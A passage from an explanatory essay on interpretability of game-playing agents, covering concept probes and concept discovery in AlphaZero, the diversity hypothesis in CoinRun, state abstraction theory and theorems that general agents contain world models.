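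The study also tested whether probes could still detect the concepts in Chess960, a form of chess that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the back-row pieces at the start. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. When the team trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts with the best type of probe, and fell from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

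Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. Their detailed results show a smaller effect, with accuracy falling by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points (7.6 on average) across the six ideas and three types of probe. Most of what the probes found in ordinary chess therefore carried over. Probes trained only on Chess960 did better in half of the 18 comparisons and worse in the other half, though they had fewer examples to learn from.

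The comparison between layers also can't show that stronger networks are less human-like, because all the layers belong to one network. McGrath and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of AlphaZero, and most of the concepts they tested became easier to read from its activations as it improved. Stockfish's threat score was an exception, matching the activations more closely at first and then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger.

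### Searching for concepts that only the machine has

A probe for human concepts can show that a layer lacks them, but not what the layer represents instead. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

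They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two late versions, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Something the stronger version had learned late in training might explain the disagreement.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the program prefers a line for a reason, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in its activations. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations after *t* moves of a worse one. They looked for a vector *v* that solves

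minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. If the purpose of the line is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, keeps the concept to a few neurons. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality. The team compared the preferred line with several worse ones, which branched off at different moves, to make *v* less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

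They checked the method on concepts that people already know. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples of concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. They also pushed the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. The earlier probing study had no intervention of this kind. The result shows that at least some of these vectors influence AlphaZero's moves.

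### Filtering for concepts that are useful and new

Most candidate vectors were not useful, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The team chose an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

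In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, training the student network on positions that illustrate a concept helped it much more than training it on random positions. After this brief training, it matched a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play to reach. Filtering the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught this way removed 97.6% of them.

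The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human experts. The team ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activations. In the same late layer, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the raw positions from the human games were slightly more varied. The team then approximated each concept vector using the main directions from each set of games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human directions for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

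The second filter is limited evidence of novelty because it measures how the network responds to human games, not what human players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. AlphaZero also trained on positions like those in its own games, so its activations might vary more on those positions for reasons unrelated to new ideas. The better test is whether strong players already find the moves.

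### What four grandmasters learned

The four pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

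| Player (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four players improved, but player 3 gained only two puzzles and player 4 only one. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept's score can change only by whole puzzles, eight rises and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence would be weaker than the published figure suggests.

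A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the pupil network was compared with one that studied random positions. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might learn to look for quiet, surprising moves and then do better on any puzzle taken from its games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. Each player also studied different concepts, and some puzzles may have been harder than others.

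The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The team describes the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

The puzzles show more clearly what may be new. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero's line first puts the bishop two squares further, on g5, where Black may attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. Players have long provoked weaknesses this way, but here the pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still be better. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

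Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only loosely, as using tactical weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They admit that what its puzzles have in common may not be obvious. If the player did learn it, people can learn to recognise something in AlphaZero that they can't yet name. It would count as a human concept under the definition used here, but only after the player had been taught it.

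Another lesson failed to teach a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero often share ideas but prioritize them differently. AlphaZero departs more readily from the rules of thumb that players learn, such as getting the king to safety early.

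### Why one reward was enough in chess

AlphaZero shows that an agent can acquire many human concepts without training on many tasks. But this result may depend on the fact that people developed their chess concepts to win at chess, which is also what AlphaZero's reward measures. King safety, for example, has a name because it helps players win. There is less reason to expect an agent to learn human concepts when people care about distinctions that don't affect the reward, such as the one between the coin and the wall in CoinRun when the coin is always by the wall.

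Even in chess, AlphaZero's training may do little to teach it some human concepts. In one puzzle, it played a move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this the wrong choice in practice, because other moves were just as safe and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong copy of itself, and its reward was the same for an easy draw and a difficult one. However, this evidence comes only from its moves, and nobody probed the network for the concept of a difficult draw.

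The grandmaster study suggests that a stronger agent may have more concepts that people lack, which fits Olah's conjecture about networks that surpass human ability. If broad training also makes an agent stronger, its representations could match existing human concepts less well for that reason alone. A fair comparison between narrow and broad training would therefore need agents of similar strength.

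None of these studies varies the number of tasks an agent is trained on. AlphaZero also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess results therefore show what a network can learn from a single reward, but not whether a network trained on several games at once would be easier to understand.

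## Varied environments under one reward

AlphaZero's games against itself kept supplying new positions, and none of the chess studies tested the effect of less variety. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, tested this in the game CoinRun. The team trained different agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with the coin always the only reward, and then judged how well people could understand what each network had learned.

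### The diversity hypothesis

The team started with an agent that played a newly generated level in every episode and ended up failing only about 1 level in 200. Its network processes the screen through five convolutional layers, which detect patterns patch by patch. The easiest features to interpret were in the third layer and detected objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour arrangements, and later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

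CoinRun's generator also works with objects, rearranging them to make each new level, but the rules of movement never change and the stock of pictures is small. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 player characters and 9 moving obstacles. Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis* because the features people could understand matched what the generator varied. According to this hypothesis, a network's features at one level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, will usually make sense to people if and only if its training varied enough at that level.

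They say "only if" because people can interpret a feature only when it is fairly general, and an agent that can succeed by memorising doesn't need to learn general features. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that always played the same levels in the same order learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

Hilton and colleagues do not claim that diversity always produces interpretable features, because a feature must also matter to the task. A CoinRun agent, for example, could see many different skies and never learn to tell them apart. They claim that a lack of diversity is usually what stops an agent from generalising, so adding diversity will very often produce interpretable features.

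A toy model shows how a network could switch from memorising examples to representing the factors behind them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, into two numbers and then rebuild the lists. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, and the directions for the 10,000 underlying factors were disordered. With many examples, it gave clean directions to five of the factors and mostly ignored the rest. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the result, found that the switch came once each factor had appeared about ten times. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that between these extremes, the best solutions memorise clusters of similar examples.

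The memorising networks in this model are orderly, but they are organised around the training examples, so a person looking for general concepts would see only noise. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in a game-playing agent, which has to choose actions, not just copy its input.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

To find what the agents' value estimates depended on, Hilton and colleagues used *attribution*, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. Let *a* be the activations in the third layer and *F* the rest of the network, from that layer up to the value estimate. Then

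attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the estimate on the way, so the contributions sum to F(a) − F(0). A coin usually raises the estimate and an enemy usually lowers it. The team then grouped the layer's 32 channels into eight features, according to which channels tended to contribute together, and looked at the screens where each feature was strongest.

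Two agents were trained for each number of levels. Two researchers scored every agent's features without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (two agents) | Features judged interpretable (range of four scores) | Average of the four |
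|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, but the agents trained on few levels had learned something different from the others. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from start to finish, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

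Generalisation and interpretability both rise in the table, but not at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels went up by 11 points while the interpretability scores showed no clear gain, so an agent can apparently get somewhat better at new levels without its features becoming easier to interpret. Most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, as the failure rate on unseen levels fell from about 26% to just over 1%.

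The scores are rough. One researcher scored an agent trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, and the other scored it at 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the process subjective and noisy, and admit that the blinding was incomplete, because a smooth value curve reveals that an agent has memorised its levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one. Even so, the lowest score at 30,000 levels (75%) is well above the highest at 1,000 (21%), and it would take a lot of bias to produce a gap that large.

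The second scoring question is a bigger worry. It lowers a feature's score if the value estimate depends on background objects, which should be irrelevant to winning. But a person might easily name such a feature ("the cloud that appears ten steps before the end") and use it to predict the agent. The scores therefore partly measure whether the agent plays for sensible reasons, and an agent that does will generalise better. Scores for consistency alone would have been more informative.

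The table also cannot show that generalising *makes* features interpretable, since adding levels could cause both. One test would be to hold the number of levels fixed and improve generalisation some other way. *Network Randomization* trains CoinRun agents on randomly altered images, which could be one such way, but it measures success and the consistency of the agents' representations, not whether people can interpret them. Good behaviour also doesn't determine the form of a model's internal representations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared language models trained to have the same odd habits and found that their interpretability depended strongly on the training method.

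### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A researcher can be wrong about what a feature does, so the team checked two of their readings by editing the agent trained on unlimited levels. If *v* is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the edit changes the next layer's weights so that this layer in effect receives

a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) v

which is the original activations with everything along *v* removed. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures from right-moving enemies rose too, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn round.

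These edits are much stronger evidence than the ratings, since they show that the agent uses the features for roughly what the researchers said. They also show how much the researchers' interpretation missed. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent hit one in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature did only about two-fifths as much damage, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. The study reports no edits to the agents trained on fewer levels, so we don't know whether their less clear features mattered less to their play.

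The directions also lay close to single channels, so the edit did little more than switch off one channel. The same is true of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), all the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders found were already present in the network's channels, and the channels were more accurate for features that track actions. This result fits the diversity hypothesis but doesn't test it, because it has no comparison agent trained on fewer puzzles.

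### The coin feature that predicted nothing

One of the features that Hilton and colleagues identified responded to coins, and it raised the value estimate. Anyone reading it would have expected the agent to want the coin. But when the researchers behind the moved-coin experiments put this same agent into levels with the coin in random places, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, just as their own agents did. The value estimate generally stopped giving the coin any credit, and no feature now seemed to detect coins regardless of what was around them. (Their modified game was based on a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the grey squares that display the character's speed, which may account for some of the change in the features.)

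*Understanding RL Vision* gives the likely explanation, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its estimates will be about the same either way, so training on more levels of this kind doesn't determine which it learns. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have collected more coins merely because it was better at staying alive.

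The variety has to separate the coin from whatever usually accompanies it, and a little variety may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until that region was quite large. It is still unsettled whether anyone could have predicted the CoinRun failure by examining the network's internals, and *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this as a problem for researchers to try.

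### More variety without clearer features

Hilton and colleagues tested whether more varied images would make the layers that detect visual patterns easier to interpret, as they should if diversity at some level makes features at that level interpretable. They used *feature visualization*, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method gives recognisable patterns on networks that classify photographs, but it gave featureless clouds of colour on the CoinRun agent. Retraining the agent with procedurally generated characters and objects made no noticeable difference, nor did adding noise to the images.

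The researchers suspect that CoinRun requires little visual skill. Even when the images vary, an agent can rely on small clusters of pixels, so the extra variety didn't force it to learn anything better. They suggest measuring diversity relative to what the task requires, which is sensible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure can be attributed to the wrong kind of variety. The visualization method may also have been at fault.

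Nobody appears to have repeated the number-of-levels experiment in a second game, although Hilton and colleagues released models trained on all 16 games in the Procgen collection, which includes CoinRun. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) applied attribution to agents in generated environments, some driven by curiosity, but compared types of agent rather than numbers of levels. The closest tests used image networks, and their results conflict.

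*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports and refines the hypothesis. The study trained networks on different shares of the possible combinations of visual concepts. With about a quarter of the combinations, a classifier could already tell the concepts apart. The concepts settled into separate, roughly perpendicular directions only when the networks trained on far more combinations. The added diversity changed how the networks stored the concepts, after the information was already available.

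*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Training on a wider range of colours made the network's representation of shape more disentangled, meaning that each dimension came closer to predicting a single attribute, but it made the representation of colour less disentangled. On a simple reading of the hypothesis, the representation of colour should have improved most.

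In the largest study with human judges, networks pretrained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than networks trained on a million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine networks. People were right about 80% of the time whichever network the unit came from, compared with 50% for guessing. More accurate networks were no easier to interpret than less accurate ones, which counts against Olah's expectation that stronger image networks have crisper concepts.

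This is weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis than it seems, because the hypothesis only requires training that is diverse enough. A million varied photographs may already meet that requirement, just as CoinRun scores levelled off after 30,000 levels. Zimmermann and colleagues do rule out the idea that legibility keeps improving as the data grows, at least for single units in image networks.

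### New levels, new rules and new rewards

The CoinRun agents trained on up to 100,000 levels, all with the same rules and reward. Hilton and colleagues think the fixed rules explain the unclear features in the later layers, which combine objects into judgements about what will happen. If they are right, an agent that learned many games with different physics should have clearer features in those layers. They note that even measuring this kind of diversity would require levels from a wider class of games.

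Varying the rules and varying the levels can have different effects. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed levels, some of which it could already complete, and found that the model's gains carried over to new layouts under the same rules. It concluded that varied levels were unnecessary and that training could concentrate on varied rules. A CoinRun agent trained from scratch on only 100 levels doesn't generalize to new levels in this way. *Witness* measured performance and didn't examine the model's features, so it doesn't show whether varied rules would make them easier to understand.

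Varying the reward can make an agent distinguish things that rearranging the scenery cannot. Suppose the coin always stands against the end wall, and a CoinRun agent must collect it in half the episodes and reach the wall without touching it in the other half. Simply running right now fails half the time, so the agent has to represent the coin and the wall as two things, even though it has never seen them apart.

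## What an agent must know to serve one reward or many

The imagined CoinRun agent had no reason to tell the coin from the wall until a second reward treated them differently. The theory of *state abstraction* makes this argument precise. A state abstraction is a rule for treating different states of the world as the same when their differences don't matter for some purpose. For a given purpose, the theory specifies the least an agent has to know, but not how the agent stores that knowledge.

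### When two states can count as one

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier definitions together into five rules. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a world with states, actions and rewards.) The strictest rule preserves a model of how the world works. If φ(s) is the class that the rule assigns to state *s*, two states can share a class only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability:

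φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a), for every action a and class C

A looser rule preserves only the *optimal action values*. The value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts perfectly from then on. The condition is then

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a), for every action a

Suppose one state gives the agent 9 points immediately, whatever it does, and another gives nothing now but 10 points a step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, every action is worth 9 points in both states. A rule that preserves optimal values can merge the two states, but a rule that preserves the model can't.

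Of the other three rules, one preserves the value of each action under every policy, one preserves the best action and its value, and one preserves only the best action. Walsh, Li and Littman compared some of these rules in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, using a small grid world whose states had a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values meant keeping both positions and the colour, because the colour set the penalty for one action. A perfect player never takes that action, so preserving only the best action and its value meant keeping just the two positions. Preserving the best action alone required only the horizontal position. That is enough to act well in the original world, but a planner with only this information in a new version of the world finds a worse policy than it could have found with more. An agent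 may therefore need to know more while learning than afterwards.

Even the strictest rule depends on the reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains that this rule compares rewards and the transitions between abstract states, not between the original ones. The rule can drop any feature of the world that doesn't affect the reward, now or later, and still count as preserving the model.

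### A corridor with sixteen states

A simple example is an agent in a corridor with four positions, a lamp that is on or off, and walls that are red or blue, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The agent can step left or right, flip the lamp's switch, or repaint the walls the other colour.

Its first task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end, which completes the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 0.81 from the first position, 0.9 from the second, 1 from the third and 0 from the end. The lamp and the walls don't affect these values or the value of any other action, so the 16 states fall into 4 classes. The strictest rule gives the same 4 classes, because the position alone determines the reward and the next position.

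A second task gives 1 point for having the lamp on, and the switch works from anywhere. An agent needs two classes for this task alone, but eight to handle both tasks. Walsh and colleagues use the same principle to transfer an abstraction to new tasks. They keep every feature that matters in at least one of several training tasks.

| What the agent has to do | What it must track | Classes |
|---|---|---|
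| Choose the best action for reaching the end | Nothing (always go right) | 1 |
| Know the value of every action for reaching the end | Position | 4 |
| Know the value of every action for turning the lamp on | Lamp | 2 |
| Both value tasks | Position and lamp | 8 |
| Both, plus a task of painting the walls blue | Position, lamp and wall colour | 16 |
| Predict the next observation, with no reward | Position, lamp and wall colour | 16 |

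The figure of eight applies only if the agent summarises its situation before it knows which task it faces. A network that receives the task as an input could track only the position during one task and only the lamp during the other. It would never need to represent both at once, so even an agent trained on many tasks can ignore part of its situation.

Dropping a feature can hurt an agent's performance when the task changes. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed this with simulated combination locks. One agent learned an abstraction with just enough detail to predict rewards on a training lock. The abstraction did not capture how the right-hand dial mattered on one of the test locks, and there the agent did worse than one with no abstraction. An abstraction based on optimal values would not have transferred between any two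 of the locks, because each had a different optimal policy.

An agent that learns to predict its next observation must keep track of the wall colour from the start, even if no task involves it. The walls are in view and stay the same colour until someone repaints them, so their current colour helps predict what the agent will see next. If the walls changed colour at random at every step, their current colour would not help predict the next one, and the agent could ignore it.

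An agent that only has to predict its own next internal representation, rather than its next observation, can do so perfectly by giving every state the same representation. To prevent this, *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) pairs that prediction with another objective, such as predicting the reward. In the corridor, an agent that predicts both its next representation and the reward for reaching the end again needs to distinguish only the four positions.

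Predicting the next observation doesn't guarantee a full model either. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a representation which preserves both transitions and observations can predict the next observation, but notes that the reverse need not hold. Suppose the lamp lit up three steps after the agent pressed the switch. The next observation would show a dark lamp whether two or three steps remained, so a one-step predictor could merge those two states. It then couldn't predict when the lamp would light.

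### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Counting classes by hand only works for toy worlds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, its policy contains a predictive model of its world. This model is an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. An experimenter can recover the model just by asking the agent to pursue different goals.

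The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. The corridor qualifies, since the agent can always walk back, flip the switch or repaint. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. A basic goal is to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can chain basic goals in a fixed order and join alternative chains with "or". The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the length of its longest chain.

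The agent also has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

To see how the recovery works, suppose the corridor's switch is unreliable and, in one state, pressing it lights the lamp 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals. The agent commits to one with its first step, then presses the switch 20 times, returning to that state before each press. If it stepped left, it succeeds when the lamp lights at most *k* times, and if it stepped right, it succeeds when the lamp lights more than *k* times.

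When *k* is 13, the lamp lights more than 13 times with probability 60.8%, so a perfect agent steps right. When *k* is 14, the lamp lights at most 14 times with probability 58.4%, so the agent steps left. The switch at 14 gives an estimate of (14 − ½)/20 = 0.675 for the true probability of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 could switch only at 15, which would give an estimate of 0.725.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error always satisfies

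|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Twenty presses make a goal of depth 41, because each press adds two steps to the chain and the opening move adds one. For a perfect agent and the 70% switch, the bound on the model's error is then about 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a depth of about 4,000. For any maximum failure rate δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays within δ on long enough goals.

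Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 41 is 0.022, more than twice the probability. An agent could treat that outcome as impossible and still meet the regret bound.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. It would press the switch to light the lamp whether that worked 90% of the time or 20%, as long as nothing else worked better. In a second theorem in the same work, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

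A policy for a single reward also reveals little, even if the agent plans far ahead. In the corridor, such a policy can list one of four actions for each of 16 states, which is at most 32 bits, too few to specify all the transition probabilities with any precision. The theorem avoids this limit by using the same agent's choices for many goals, since each goal yields another choice.

Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must learn a *causal* model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose that a warning light always comes on in the same step as the lamp. An agent can pursue any goal in that corridor without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know if someone might disconnect one of them.

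Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps through it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. For those with the least, it was still 0.155 at depth 600, because deeper goals cannot recover what an agent never learned.

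But these agents planned with an explicit model that the experimenters had built in. The experiment therefore shows that queries can recover a built-in model. It does not test whether a network trained on many goals without one would become competent enough for the theorem to apply.

### How general the agent has to be

Few agents could meet the same regret bound on every goal, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some can't. The proof covers agents that choose each action from the current state and goal, without memory or randomness. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any failure rate between 0 and 1, it does worse than the bound allows on some sufficiently deep goal.

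This is less damaging than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues' proof doesn't use all the goals. To recover one transition probability, it needs only about as many composite goals as there are trials. Lu and colleagues build on this by certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate the switch, its implied probability for the switch must be close to the truth. With 20 trials and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound on the error for the 70% switch is about 0.06, and nearly half of that remains however many trials are added. The agent may still be completely wrong about repainting the walls if no goal tests it. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against a world that is already known.

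Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the two switch goals. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. With *m* trials, the error for a random policy is at most

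√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With the 70% switch, 20 trials and a failure rate of 0.2, this comes to about 0.23, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes suggests that an agent can partly avoid learning its world by mixing strategies.

Oddly, the result also holds when the agent can't see the full state. Even if every state looked identical, a sufficiently good agent would still have to "contain" the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the test goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually visit the right state and press the switch often enough, without noticing. Only the first step requires knowledge, because it depends on the probability of success. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same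 could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

A separate theorem by Cifuentes requires less generality, though it applies only to agents that don't act at random. With 20 presses, the original choice between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" is a single goal that joins more than a million chains, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals joining two chains are enough. The experimenter might offer a choice between lighting the lamp three times in a row and failing to light it on a single press. For the 70% switch, a perfect agent prefers the three successes (34% against 30%), but it prefers one failure to four successes (30% against 24%). Those two preferences place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*,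 faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

These goals are still unusual, since no ordinary collection of games requires an agent to return to one exact state and repeat an action until it has succeeded a certain number of times. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be sufficient. That seems likely, but nobody has shown that the tasks in typical multi-task training are sufficient. An agent trained on fifty games could do well at all of them and still have large gaps in its model where the details didn't matter to any of the games.

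### From a recovered model to a readable network

A network's choices come from its weights and activations, so any information in its policy must also exist somewhere in the network. Richens and colleagues take this as theoretical support for looking for world models inside agents. This support is limited because the theorem allows the information to take almost any form. An agent could pass the test of the unreliable switch with a table of 20 stored answers, "step right" for *k* up to 13 and "step left" from 14 on. A researcher could calculate the estimate of 0.675 from this table but would not find a probability stored in the agent.

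A real network can't store a separate answer for every goal, and computing all the answers from a shared estimate may be more efficient. That is a reason to expect some structure, but it isn't part of the proof. The queries reveal only the agent's actions, so two networks with the same policy give the same recovered model, even if one stores each fact in its own neuron and the other mixes all the facts across its neurons. Separate theorems deal with the form of representations.

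The recovered model may not be very easy to understand either. For the corridor, it is a list of 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 probabilities. Recovering them would take about 20,000 queries at 20 per probability, or about 5,000 with a search that halves the range each time. The experimenter must also supply the list of states and phrase every goal in terms of them. The method can't reveal a concept missing from that list, so it couldn't have found the ideas in AlphaZero's play that people had no names for.

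The theorem also can't be used to find out what an agent is pursuing. It shows how to recover the agent's model from its policy and its goal, assuming that the agent competently pursues the goal it is given. In the moved-coin experiments, the goal was in doubt. An agent that ran to the wall when asked to fetch the coin would violate the regret bound, so the guarantee would not hold in the case where it was needed. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers an agent's beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts consistently with them, but this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

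Unlike probing, querying needs no access to the network's weights or activations and no labelled examples, and the same procedure works for any agent that satisfies the assumptions. However, an agent that knows its world well but plans badly may fail the regret bound. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might then find knowledge their method misses.

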